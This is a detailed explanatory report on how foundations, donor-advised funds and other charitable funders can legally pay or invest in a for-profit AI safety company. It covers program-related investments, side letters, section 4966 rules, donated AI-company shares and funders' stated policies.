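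If the company closes after two years and its shares become worthless, the foundation loses its $2 million investment, the same amount it would have spent on a grant. The investment still counts towards the foundation's required payout, and the loss does not trigger the tax on risky investments. The public still has whatever the researchers published. IRS examiners may ask to see the foundation's original inquiry and the company's reports, so the foundation should keep both.

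**If the company sells for $150 million** and nobody has diluted the foundation's stake, the foundation receives $15 million. The first $2 million repays money it had already counted as charitable spending, so it must add that amount to its required payout. According to Brest, it has a year to spend the money on charity again. The other $13 million is a gain, on which the foundation owes about $181,000 in tax at 1.39%, the current rate on net investment income according to Counsel Stack's *Excise tax based on investment income*. The remaining $12.8 million joins the endowment and adds about $640,000 to the required payout each year.

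If the company sells for very little, a foundation that holds ordinary shares may receive nothing. Venture capital funds often hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the company sold for $5 million and the funds were owed $5 million, a foundation with a 10% stake would get nothing, rather than $500,000. The foundation should ask for the same class of shares as the funds, or use a lower figure in its estimates.

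A foundation also has to decide which of its internal budgets should bear the risk. The Gates Foundation charges the expected loss on each PRI to the team whose charitable goals it serves, and takes the rest from a central fund. In 2014 it bought $11 million of shares in bKash, a mobile payments company in Bangladesh that served many poor customers. It expected to lose half the money, so the programme team had to contribute $5.5 million from its grants budget. By the same method, the AI safety team at the example foundation would contribute $500,000 of the $2 million. Charging the team gives staff a reason to compare the PRI with the grants they could have made instead, but it does not affect how much of the PRI counts towards the payout.

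The Gates Foundation also gave bKash a $4 million grant for work that would help poor people but do little for the company's business, such as pilot programmes with nonprofits. An AI safety funder could similarly make a grant for interpretability research that no customer wants and a PRI for a tool that could earn money. The grant would not dilute the founders' shares, and the foundation would have a stake only in the work that might produce a profit.

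### Loans, convertible notes and guarantees

A loan is the simplest kind of PRI. If the foundation lent the company $2 million for five years at 2%, it would receive $40,000 a year in interest and its $2 million back at the end. It could later extend the loan to give the company more time to become financially stable, and the loan would still qualify as a PRI, as in one of the Treasury's oldest examples.

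A company losing $1.5 million a year may have no means of repaying a loan. The Gates Foundation considered lending to bKash but decided that the debt could slow the company's growth and discourage commercial investors. A loan is better suited to a safety company that has a contract or steady customers whose payments will cover the debt.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, usually when the company next raises money from investors. It lets the foundation and the company put off deciding what the company is worth. The note should state from the outset when it converts and at what price. If the foundation negotiated a conversion a week before a profitable takeover, the IRS could regard that as a change made to earn more money, and the investment could stop being a PRI. Brown describes a note that the foundation may convert only if the company meets agreed public-benefit targets.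 This ties the shares more closely to the charitable purpose but makes the note harder to draft.

A foundation can also guarantee a company's debt. In the Treasury's example, a bank will lend to a child-care charity only if a foundation promises to repay the loan if the charity defaults, and the charity agrees to reimburse the foundation for anything it pays. The same arrangement might help a safety company rent $550,000 of computing from a supplier that doubts its credit.

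Investing through a fund is more complicated. If a fund or company is a partnership for tax purposes, as many venture funds are, the IRS treats its activities as the foundation's own when deciding whether the foundation still qualifies for exemption. In 2016 the Treasury declined to include an example of investing in a partnership because the outcome depends on too many facts. Buying shares in a corporation, such as the example company, avoids this problem.

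### Side letters

Standard share-purchase documents protect an investor's money but not its charitable purpose. A foundation therefore usually puts its own terms in a separate agreement, or side letter. For instance, when the Gates Foundation buys shares in biotechnology start-ups, it adds a "Global Access" agreement that requires them to make their products affordable in low-income countries.

Under the IRS's *Terms of program-related investments*, the company must sign much the same promises about using and repaying the money as it would for a grant. But if the foundation bought shares, the company only has to repay what the law allows it to distribute to shareholders, because creditors usually have to be paid first.

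For the example company, the side letter could also include:

- the publication deadline, open licence and independent review that the foundation would put in a grant agreement;
- a licence for the foundation to have someone else finish the research if the company abandons it;
- a "put right", which lets the foundation make the company buy back its shares if it breaks its charitable commitments;
- a duty to tell the foundation about any planned takeover or change of strategy, and to make a buyer take over the publication commitments.

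The put right may be worthless when the foundation most needs it, because a failing company won't have the cash to buy back the shares and the law may not allow it to. The licence is more dependable because the foundation can use it straight away. Brest's article describes similar rights at the Gates Foundation, which also prefers sending an observer to board meetings to appointing a director.

An exit condition can help show that a foundation invested for a charitable purpose. For example, the foundation might agree to offer its shares for sale once the company has published all the results and can fund its public work from revenue. The Treasury does not require a foundation to sell when a company becomes profitable, but it considers an exit condition tied to the charitable purpose potentially important evidence.

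Owning shares also gives the foundation a conflict of interest. If the company wants to delay a paper by six months to get ahead of its competitors, the delay could make the foundation's stake more valuable. The staff who monitor publication should not be judged on the investment's return.

Foundations often get a lawyer's written opinion before making a PRI, and the Gates Foundation does so every time. The opinion can protect the foundation's managers from personal tax, as it can for grants. A foundation may also ask the IRS for a private ruling, but it doesn't need one.

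### When the charitable purpose lapses

A change in terms does not end a PRI's status if the foundation makes it mainly for charitable reasons or to protect its money prudently. In one Treasury example, a foundation owns all the voting shares of a company that runs into trouble. The foundation may sell the company, lease out its assets or hand control to outside managers, even though each choice would reduce the charitable benefit.

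A program-related investment can lose its status after a "critical change in circumstances". The regulation's examples are an investment that comes to serve an illegal purpose or the private purposes of the foundation or its managers. It does not mention a change of business strategy. A cautious foundation would assume that it might count if a company completely abandoned the charitable work.

Suppose the example company stops its interpretability research after a year, with $1 million unspent, and starts making marketing software. The foundation should immediately ask for the $1 million back and use its rights under the side letter. The tax on risky investments cannot apply until the 30th day after the foundation or one of its managers actually learns of a critical change. Adler & Colvin advise that a foundation avoids the tax if it ends the investment within those 30 days. Shares in a private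 company are hard to sell that quickly, so the foundation needs to agree on a way to exit before it invests.

If the foundation still holds the shares after that, it could owe $200,000 a year unless they would qualify as a prudent ordinary investment. Other rules may also apply again. The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*, a guide for examiners, tells them to consider how a former PRI affects the foundation's payout, the limits on its business holdings, and the taxes on self-dealing and forbidden spending.

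A takeover for cash is easier to handle. If a large AI developer pays $60 million for the example company and closes the project, the foundation receives $6 million and no longer holds an investment that could break the rules. The foundation has made a profit but may have lost the research, so the side letter should bind the buyer.

If the developer pays with its own shares, the foundation receives $6 million of stock in a business it did not choose for charitable reasons. Shares received in certain tax-free corporate reorganisations are exempt from the tax on risky investments, so the foundation may not have to sell at once. But it would probably have to treat the shares as an ordinary investment, and the limits on business holdings would apply.

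### Investing from the endowment instead

A foundation can also buy shares in a safety company with its endowment, the money it invests to pay for future grants. Funders often call this a mission-related investment, although the tax code does not use the term. The foundation may seek a profit, but it must invest prudently.

IRS Notice 2015-62, *Investments Made for Charitable Purposes*, confirmed that managers may consider the foundation's mission when they choose ordinary investments. They do not have to pick the highest return, the lowest risk or the shares that are easiest to sell. A foundation may accept a lower expected return from a company that furthers its purposes than it could get from an unrelated one.

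| | PRI | Mission-related investment |
|---|---|---|
| Can profit be a significant purpose? | No | Yes |
| Does the tax on risky investments apply? | No | Yes, if the investment is imprudent |
| Does it count towards the annual payout? | Yes | No |
| Does it increase the assets on which the foundation calculates its payout? | No | Yes |
| Must the foundation exercise expenditure responsibility over a company? | Yes | No |
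| Do the limits on business holdings apply? | No | Yes |

Buying 10% of the example company would be a doubtful use of the endowment. The IRS notice allows a lower return, but the foundation expects to lose a quarter of its investment even before accounting for dilution and discounting. A very large foundation could argue that $2 million hardly affects its portfolio, but its managers would still have to explain why the purchase was prudent.

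If the foundation instead believes there is a 20% chance of the $150 million sale, its expected proceeds are $3 million, a return of about 7% a year over six years before dilution. The foundation could then reasonably consider the shares an ordinary investment, especially if venture funds were paying the same price. It could still try to treat them as a PRI, but it would need better evidence that it was not buying them for the profit.

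### How rarely foundations use PRIs

Brown estimates that 421 foundations, or about 0.4% of those in the United States, made a PRI in 2023. Together they spent $1.35 billion, an average of about $3.2 million each. The count is approximate because many foundations wrongly report ordinary grants and investments as PRIs, and Brown had to check the 2023 tax returns by hand. An earlier study from Indiana University's Lilly Family School of Philanthropy found that fewer than 1% of foundations made a PRI in any year from 1990 to 2010.

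One common explanation is that foundations separate the staff who make grants from the staff who manage investments. Grant staff may not know how to value a company, and investment staff may dislike a deal they expect to lose money on. In a 2018 Venn Foundation survey that Brown cites, 73% of foundation staff blamed a lack of awareness of PRIs, and 87% blamed limited experience and capacity among staff and boards. Legal opinions add to the cost, and one foundation told Brown that it tries to avoid expenditure responsibility because it takes extra time and money.

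Fear of the IRS is harder to justify as a reason. In the 2024 financial year, the agency carried out only 72 examinations in the category that includes foundations' annual returns. Even if all 72 were of foundations, that would be less than 0.07% of all foundations. Foundations still have to follow the law, but the main obstacles seem to be internal.

Brown also interviewed staff at 36 foundations that had started making PRIs between 2016 and 2023. About half found them difficult. One called the experience "agonizing", while others found PRIs no harder than grants. These interviews cannot show how hard PRIs would be for foundations that have never tried one. Some of the easier deals were also simple loans or investments through experienced intermediaries. Brown advises beginners to start with a loan to an established nonprofit, ideally one they have funded before.

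Buying shares in an AI safety start-up would be a much harder first PRI for these newcomers, and a large one by their standards. By the end of 2023, the median foundation in Brown's sample had put $1.5 million into all its PRIs combined, less than the example company wants for a single project.

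## Paying or investing through a donor-advised fund

A donor without a foundation can support the example company through a donor-advised fund (DAF). Suppose a software engineer put $3 million into a DAF several years ago, took the tax deduction, and now wants to use $2 million of it to pay for the interpretability project. The engineer can only recommend the payment, so the company should wait for the sponsor's signature before it hires anyone.

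### Grants to a company

Congress wrote the main rules in 2006. Section 4966, in the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), puts a tax on "taxable distributions" from an account. Whether a payment is taxable depends mainly on who receives it:

- A payment to an individual is always taxable, however charitable its purpose.
- A payment to a company is taxable unless it has a charitable purpose and the sponsor exercises expenditure responsibility, following the same procedure as a foundation.
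- A payment to most public charities, to the sponsor itself or to another DAF is not taxable.

The first rule affects AI safety because some researchers work independently. The sponsor could not pay one of the company's three researchers directly, but it could make a grant to the company for the same project, and the company could then pay the researcher's wages.

If the sponsor paid the company $2 million without exercising expenditure responsibility, the sponsor would owe a tax of 20% of the payment, or $400,000. A fund manager who agreed to the payment knowing that it was taxable would owe 5%, up to $10,000. "Fund manager" includes directors and employees with authority over the payment, so a grants officer could be personally liable. The engineer would owe nothing under this section.

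Unlike the foundation rules, section 4966 has no second tax for failing to correct the payment.

The engineer may know the company well and can share that knowledge, but the sponsor has to carry out the inquiry, sign the agreement and collect the reports. It must keep collecting reports until the company has spent the grant, even if the engineer loses interest.

### Payments that benefit the donor

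Public charities can normally pay their insiders a fair price, but section 4958 is stricter for DAFs. If an account makes a grant, loan or similar payment to its donor, its advisor, their family members or a company in which these people together hold more than 35% of the votes, the whole payment counts as an excess benefit, even if the account got fair value in return.

Suppose the example company's two founders, who own 60% of it, had both given to the account. If the account then granted the company $2 million, the full amount would be an excess benefit, even if the research was worth that much. The company would owe $500,000 in tax and would have to repay the grant with interest. If it didn't repay in time, it would owe another $4 million in tax.

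Section 4967 covers less direct gains. It applies when a donor, advisor or related person recommends a distribution that gives any of them a "more than incidental" benefit. The tax is 125% of the benefit, and the IRS can collect it from either the person who gave the advice or the person who benefited. A fund manager who knowingly agreed to the distribution owes 10% of the benefit, up to $10,000. The IRS cannot charge this tax on a distribution already taxed under section 4958.

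For example, the engineer might own 15% of the company, which is too little to trigger the 35% rule. If the grant paid for $600,000 of research that the company had already budgeted for, the company would save $600,000 and the engineer's stake would gain about $90,000. If that gain were more than incidental, the tax would be $112,500. The statute does not define "more than incidental", so a sponsor may well refuse any grant to a company in which the donor owns shares.

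A personal promise can create the same problem. If the engineer had signed a contract to pay the company $2 million, a payment from the DAF would settle the engineer's own debt. The IRS suggested in 2017 that it might allow some payments that a charity treats as fulfilling a donor's pledge, but this did not extend to companies. A donor should therefore offer to recommend a grant rather than promise to make one.

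### Buying shares or lending from the account

Section 4966 taxes only distributions, so it matters whether buying shares in a company counts as one. The statute doesn't answer this. Regulations that the Treasury and the IRS proposed in 2023 would define a distribution as almost any payment or transfer from an account, but would generally exclude investments. The Treasury reasons that an investment typically just converts one form of property into another. If the sponsor pays $2 million for shares worth $2 million, the account still holds $2 million of charitable assets, and the sponsor would not need to exercise expenditure responsibility.

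The exclusion would cover shares and loans held to obtain "income or funds", including those chosen partly for charitable reasons. It would not cover an interest-free loan, which earns nothing. The Treasury expects to treat such a loan as a distribution, so one to the example company would require expenditure responsibility, and one to an individual would always be taxable.

A loan at 2% is harder to classify. It would earn the account $40,000 a year on $2 million, but a commercial lender would charge a company that is losing money far more interest. Two months after the proposal appeared, Adler & Colvin considered it an open question whether below-market loans might also be distributions. The Treasury had asked for comments on where to draw the line.

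Congress wrote the rules for program-related investments (PRIs) for private foundations, so they do not settle what a DAF sponsor may do. A sponsor has little reason to classify an investment as a PRI, because it does not face the tax on risky investments and the law does not require a minimum annual payout from a DAF. It can buy shares without proving that the purchase is primarily charitable, though its directors must still invest prudently.

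An investment that would qualify as a PRI may still need more care than an ordinary one. If the sponsor expected the 10% stake in the example company to return $3 million, it could reasonably say it was buying the shares to obtain income. If it expected only $1.5 million back, the purchase would look more like a grant. Adler & Colvin suggest sponsors may wish to exercise expenditure responsibility in such cases. The proposed DAF rules refer to the foundation rules on expenditure responsibility, which treat PRIs as grants.

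The table shows how the proposal would apply to different uses of the account.

| Use of the account | Treatment under the 2023 proposal | Expenditure responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million research grant to the company | Distribution | Yes |
| $80,000 contract with the company for a study | Distribution | Yes |
| Loan to the company at 0% | Distribution | Yes |
| Loan to the company at 2% | Unclear | Advisable |
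| Shares bought for a return and partly for charitable reasons | Investment | No |
| Shares bought mainly for charitable reasons | Unclear | Advisable |
| Grant to an independent public charity | Distribution | No |

Under the proposal, any use of an account that gives the donor more than an incidental benefit would also count as a distribution, even if it is structured as an investment. Using the account to buy the engineer's own shares in the company would therefore be risky. The limits on business holdings also apply, and they count the donor's shares together with the account's.

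If the account later sold its shares at a profit, the engineer could recommend new grants and investments with the proceeds but could not take any of the money.

### Other changes in the 2023 proposal

Some commenters asked the Treasury not to count payments for goods and services as distributions, but it declined. A sponsor that used a DAF to buy the $80,000 study from the example company would therefore need to exercise expenditure responsibility, although a foundation would not.

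By law, an account that pays only one identified organisation is not a DAF, and other commenters asked for that exception to include companies doing charitable work. The Treasury refused because it feared donors would use such funds to get around other tax rules. Under the proposal, only a fund for a single public charity or government body would qualify for the exception, so an "Example Company Research Fund" would still be a DAF if its donors could advise on it.

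The proposal would also stop donors from using a charity as a conduit. If a planned series of payments produced a result that section 4966 is meant to prevent, the IRS would treat the series as one distribution. The Treasury's example is a donor who recommends a grant to a charity after arranging for the charity to pass the money to an individual. An arrangement that sent $2 million through a charity to the example company, with nobody exercising expenditure responsibility, would risk similar treatment. Adler & Colvin suggest that a DAF could make a grant or loan to a public charity that then makes its own investments, but the charity would need to decide on those investments independently.

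Another change would affect donors whose wealth managers find them start-ups to invest in. A wealth manager who handled both the donor's personal assets and the DAF would generally count as an adviser to the account, so any fee the account paid them would automatically be an excess benefit. The proposal exempts advisers who serve the sponsor as a whole, such as one who works for all 1,000 of a sponsor's DAFs and charges them uniformly.

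The Treasury had still not finalized these rules in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*. Final regulations had been on the government's 2025–26 priority list (Nonprofit Law Blog, *Treasury and IRS 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan*). The next year's list came out on September 29, 2026. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) highlights only "guidance" on "certain donor advised fund arrangements", which could be much narrower than the full set of rules.

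The Council on Foundations (2026) asked the Treasury to finish the section 4966 regulations and also propose rules under section 4967, because each section is hard to understand without the other. Until the section 4966 regulations are final, the proposal does not bind sponsors, but it is the best guide to how the IRS reads the law. The 2026–27 list also includes new regulations on expenditure responsibility, under the heading of reducing burdens. Section 4966 takes that procedure from the foundation rules, so any simplification should help sponsors too.

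### Why a sponsor may refuse

A sponsor can turn down a grant that the law allows, and it often has good reasons to. The sponsor, not the donor, would owe the tax if something went wrong, and it would have to monitor the company for years. The Treasury expects most DAF distributions to go to public charities, which don't need such monitoring, so many sponsors have little reason to build a system for other grants.

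The costs can be high compared with what a sponsor earns. Suppose the engineer's sponsor charges 0.6% a year, or $18,000 on a $3 million account. If its first grant to a company required $16,000 of legal advice and staff time, as the foundation's did in the earlier example, the expense would use up almost the whole year's fee. The sponsor could charge the extra cost to the account. The proposed regulations would generally allow this if the charge was reasonable, but not if the money went to the donor or a related person.

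Investments bring different problems. A sponsor that holds shares in a private company has to value them, respond to takeover offers and perhaps decide whether to invest more. It may be unable to sell the shares when the donor wants to recommend a grant. For these reasons, a sponsor might offer only a menu of public funds, or accept private investments only above a certain size.

A donor should ask for the sponsor's policy in writing before giving, because the gift is irrevocable. The policy should cover whether the sponsor pays for-profit companies, the minimum amount, the fees, and who drafts and monitors the agreement. The sponsor's policy on investments may differ from its policy on grants.

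A donor who has already given money to an unwilling sponsor can ask it to transfer the money to a DAF at another sponsor. Section 4966 does not tax the transfer, but the first sponsor must agree to it. The donor could also recommend a grant to a public charity that funds safety research and makes its own funding decisions.

### The shares that AI company staff are giving away

These rules could soon apply to far more money. Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $87.64 on November 23.

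About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for donating shares. The company matches pledges three-for-one for longer-serving employees and one-for-one for newer ones. With the higher match, a $500,000 gift of shares would generate $2 million for charity, enough to pay for the example project.

The table shows the main commitments that Canelakes reports. The values are estimates and use different share prices.

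| Commitment | Estimated value | Share price used |
|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | About $95 |
| Anthropic's match on those pledges | $53 billion | About $95 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund (5% of the company) | $74 billion | $87.64 |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | $83 |

Only part of this is likely to end up in DAFs. The Public Benefit Fund is an LLC that Anthropic owns, so the DAF rules do not apply to it. The founders have not decided who will receive their shares or when, and Anthropic describes their pledges in its filing with the securities regulator as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

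The employees' shares are the most relevant here. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic works with DAF providers such as Daffy and pays the match in Class N shares. These shares have no voting rights, but they generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A sponsor should therefore be able to sell them much like any other Anthropic shares.

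The money will take time to arrive because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Even then, a DAF has no deadline for spending and no minimum annual payout. Private foundations holding the employees' shares and the match, worth an estimated $76 billion, would have to pay out roughly $3.8 billion a year.

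OpenAI had not listed its shares by August 2026. It had filed confidential papers in June but had set no date, according to 李's *IPO前再套现* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Current and former staff had just sold about $7 billion of shares at a company valuation of $852 billion. Сарычева's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* reported that the listing might slip to 2027. The largest charitable holding in OpenAI belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not a DAF. The foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

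Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the two listings could create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. In an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said this would lead to around $40 billion a year in donations if donors spent 10% of the assets annually. That would be less than a tenth of all US giving. Ransohoff made the estimate before Anthropic listed, and it depends on share prices and on donors keeping their promises. Much of the money may go to other causes, such as global health.

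### Using donated shares to fund other safety companies

Donated Anthropic or OpenAI shares can finance other safety companies. The sponsor can sell the shares, then either grant the proceeds to the example company and exercise expenditure responsibility, or invest them in the company. Section 4966 applies in the same way whether the account began with shares or cash.

The sponsor should sell before it commits to a fixed sum. An account holding $2 million of Anthropic shares at $95 a share would have been worth about $1.85 million at $87.64. If the sponsor had already signed the example company's agreement, the account would have been about $155,000 short.

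Funding the donor's own employer would be much harder to justify. An Anthropic employee who recommended a grant for Anthropic's alignment team might still own Anthropic shares and might work on the project. If the company's matching shares went into the same account, Anthropic might count as a donor too, and the whole grant could then be an excess benefit. An employee who had invested personally in another safety start-up would face the problems described earlier for the engineer with a 15% stake.

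Employees who want to fund companies together could instead give to a pooled fund at a public charity, if they are willing to give up their influence over particular grants. Under the 2023 proposal, a fund with many donors would not be a DAF if none of them had, or reasonably expected to have, a say over its money because of their gifts. A donor could sit on the fund's committee only if the charity chose that person for relevant expertise, using objective criteria, and the donor was not a significant contributor. The committee would need at least three members, no more than a third of them related to one another. The charity could then pay companies under the lighter rules for public charities and fund individual researchers.

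Some recipients may not want the money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI developers. A company that hopes to review Anthropic's models has a particular reason for caution, because the safety policy Anthropic announced in February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. If a sponsor planned to pay the reviewer in instalments from unsold Anthropic shares, the reviewer would have a reason to want the share price to stay high. Selling the shares first would remove that incentive, but critics might still question a reviewer funded by Anthropic's staff.

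## What charitable funders of AI safety have done

Several kinds of charitable funder could legally pay the example company its $2 million, but each decides whether to do so. Policies on funding companies vary between funders and, at Coefficient Giving, between calls for proposals. Payments are harder to trace than policies, partly because funders do not always name the legal entity that paid.

### Coefficient Giving's stated policies

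Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. To find more recipients, it launched a call for people who want to start new AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* describes the ideal applicants as "philanthropic founders" who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits.

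Coefficient Giving is willing to consider funding a public benefit corporation if that structure would probably make the organisation more effective and the work has a charitable purpose, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for the call. It does not expect to fund other for-profits. It says that it is best positioned to fund nonprofits, and that paying a company adds some complexity and time. If an applicant agrees, it will forward the best opportunities to investors who care about safety.

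The law requires a charitable purpose but doesn't require the company to be a public benefit corporation (PBC). Coefficient Giving may treat this form as a quick sign that the founders will put their mission first.

Project Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, and $2 million to $20 million to launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months. It also offers larger sums, which can exceed $200 million. The example company's two-year project would fall at the bottom of the middle range. The company already exists, but Coefficient Giving also wants to hear from people who would start a new team inside an existing organisation.

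Founders can get the smallest grants before setting up a legal entity, so they can test an idea before deciding whether to turn it into a company. A DAF sponsor would owe tax on such a grant to an individual.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, allowed companies and individuals to apply but held them to a higher standard than nonprofits. The funder planned to spend $8 million to $10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Later in February, it began winding down its forecasting programme and expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced.

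Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, was open to restricted grants for AI governance work inside companies. Such grants pay only for a named project. In a footnote to its *Request for proposals*, it wrote that it expected them to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons". It limited general support to 501(c)(3) charities, their foreign equivalents and 501(c)(4) social welfare organisations. The law likewise bars a foundation from giving general support to a company.

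A later version of the governance call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, closed in January 2026. It still invited applications from people in industry, but organisations without US charitable status faced extra checks. Both versions let applicants share their proposals with more than 20 other philanthropists. Open Philanthropy noted that those donors might have different limits, so a company that Good Ventures could not easily fund might find a donor among them.

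Another 2026 funding call, on global health and wellbeing as AI transforms the economy, accepts for-profits "where structured appropriately", according to a forum copy of *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. Arizona State University's notice to its faculty, *Funding Opportunity* (2026), gives the same condition. That wording could cover a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company with a separate charitable project. The largest grants run from $1 million to $10 million, usually over two years.

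Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the call closest to the example project, was less open to companies. It offered about $40 million for technical work, including interpretability, through five types of grant: research expenses, single projects, start-up money for academic labs, support for existing research institutes, and support for new ones. It mentioned companies mainly as suppliers of computing, access to AI models and human-generated data. A company might have applied for a single-project grant, since those covered salaries, but Open Philanthropy had clearly designed the call for universities and nonprofits.

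### Investing in companies and giving the shares away

In October 2026, after Project Tailwind began, Coefficient Giving committed to donating any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a UK charity that funds mosquito nets. According to AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), this will be Coefficient Giving's standard practice. The commitment suggests that it now expects to invest in companies regularly.

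Coefficient Giving argues that some of the most important safety work happens in companies, and that taking shares in them returns to philanthropy some of the value its money creates. It aims to keep its AI policy work credibly independent by giving the shares away immediately. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies.

Suppose one of Coefficient Giving's entities bought 10% of the example company for $2 million and gave the shares to AMF. If the company later sold for $150 million, AMF would receive $15 million before any dilution, and the funder would receive nothing.

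AMF calls these deals "investments", which could mean either PRIs or ordinary investments. A foundation that wanted to treat one as a PRI could point out that it had given up any profit for itself. But it would need to show that it bought the shares mainly to support the safety research. Buying them to raise money for mosquito nets would resemble the Treasury's example of a failed PRI.

The arrangement also leaves Coefficient Giving with a weak indirect interest in the companies. It has supported AMF for 15 years, so if the shares became very valuable, it could give AMF less and spend the savings elsewhere.

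Donating the shares would normally transfer their voting rights too. A recipient such as a malaria charity would have no particular reason to push for prompt publication of interpretability results, so Coefficient Giving would need a separate contract with the company to secure its publication terms.

### What it has paid companies to do

The clearest record of payments to an AI safety company is for Conjecture, a London start-up that received at least three grants, all for training programmes. Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 for a London extension of MATS, a programme that gives new alignment researchers seminars and mentors. Conjecture was to provide office space and operations support. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another $245,000 for the London extension of the programme's third cohort. It also recommended $223,569 for Conjecture to host ARENA, which teaches machine-learning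 skills to people interested in AI safety.

The three grants total about $926,000, less than half of what the example company is seeking. They paid for education, which is a charitable purpose, and directly benefited the trainees, so they are weak evidence that the funder would pay for a company's own research. Conjecture may also have benefited, since the programmes brought potential recruits into its office. The IRS counted access to recruits as a private benefit in its 2024 letter on AI competitions, though the sponsors' interests were much more central in that case.

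Open Philanthropy split its support for ARENA between Conjecture and AI Safety Support, which received $146,165. Good Ventures lists the AI Safety Support grant on its own website, under the title *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Technical Program*, which suggests that Good Ventures paid it. It is less clear who paid Conjecture's grants, because Open Philanthropy says only that it "recommended" them. It is therefore also unclear whether the payer had to exercise expenditure responsibility.

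The 2017 grant to OpenAI is not another example, because it went to a nonprofit.

Outside AI, Open Philanthropy has invested in companies and has sometimes accepted a good deal of secrecy. Its *Impossible Foods — R&D Investment* (2017) describes a November 2016 investment in a company that makes plant-based meat. Open Philanthropy wanted substitutes for chicken, eggs and fish because producing those foods harms very large numbers of animals. Its scientific adviser thought highly of the company's founder, and its staff interviewed key scientists and executives and tried the company's burger.

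Open Philanthropy hoped its money would help Impossible Foods bring important products to market a few years sooner. It did not argue that the company would fail otherwise, since Google Ventures, Bill Gates and others had already funded the company. Funding a safety company that would eventually develop a useful tool anyway might be justified in a similar way, if an earlier release could prevent serious harm.

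At the company's request, Open Philanthropy agreed not to disclose the terms of the deal. Senior executives informally agreed to use the money to speed up work on several foods, and Open Philanthropy planned to check progress every 6 to 12 months for two years. Open Philanthropy calls the deal an investment, not a PRI. A PRI would have required written commitments and annual reports, which the undisclosed terms may or may not have included.

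It is also unclear who invested. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation only in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator that helped create it. Before that it was a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, so a different legal entity probably made the investment.

Open Philanthropy also backed two drug companies at an early stage, recommending $5 million for EicOsis, which was developing a non-opioid painkiller, and $5.4 million for VasoRX, which was testing a treatment for vascular disease. It hoped that early research would help each company attract other investors. A safety funder could use the same approach for a promising but unproven monitoring tool. That approach would suit the example company's interpretability project less well, because nobody expects that research to become profitable.

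### Other charitable funders

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, accepts companies that can justify their need for a grant, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a summary on an effective altruism website. The example company could point out that neither its customers nor its investors will pay for the project. But Foresight's grants range from $10,000 to just over $300,000, and it gives $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, so the full $2 million would take about 40% of its annual budget. The company might do better to ask for the $50,000 it needs for outside review.

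Some funders let a company take part in a project without leading it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research on interacting AI systems, limits funding to educational, scientific and other charitable organisations, but companies may join projects as partners. A university could lead such a project and publish the results while the example company contributed engineers or data. The company would give up control of the research, but the funder would not have to oversee a grant to a business.

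Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, offers grants large enough for the whole project. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, another summary, lists grants of up to $1 million and of $1 million to $5 million or more, for one to three years. Researchers, teams and institutions worldwide can apply, so it is unclear whether a company could receive a grant directly.

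The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. *AI safety funder bulletin* gives its range as $5,000 to $200,000, so even its largest grant would cover only a tenth of the example project. In the fund's *April 2023* (2023), it reported that it was spending about $1 million a month that spring, that Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of its funding in 2022, and that it wanted to become more independent. When one large donor supports several funders, a company that fails to persuade that donor may have fewer alternatives than a list of funders suggests.

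Manifund, founded in 2023, lets people called regrantors independently choose projects to fund. It can make grants within days and keeps its platform fully public, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. That would suit a company willing to describe its research openly and able to do so without revealing trade secrets.

AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 to pay for independent research. At launch, it planned to support researchers at start-ups, among others, so companies are eligible in principle. But a company that evaluates the developers' models would have to consider how taking their money affects its independence.

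The OpenAI Foundation's first open grant programme, the $50 million People-First AI Fund, was for US nonprofits and did not focus on safety research, so it is little guide to how the foundation would treat a safety company. The foundation could fund such a company without exercising expenditure responsibility, but it has a stake in OpenAI, so a grant to a company that tests OpenAI's models would raise a conflict of interest.

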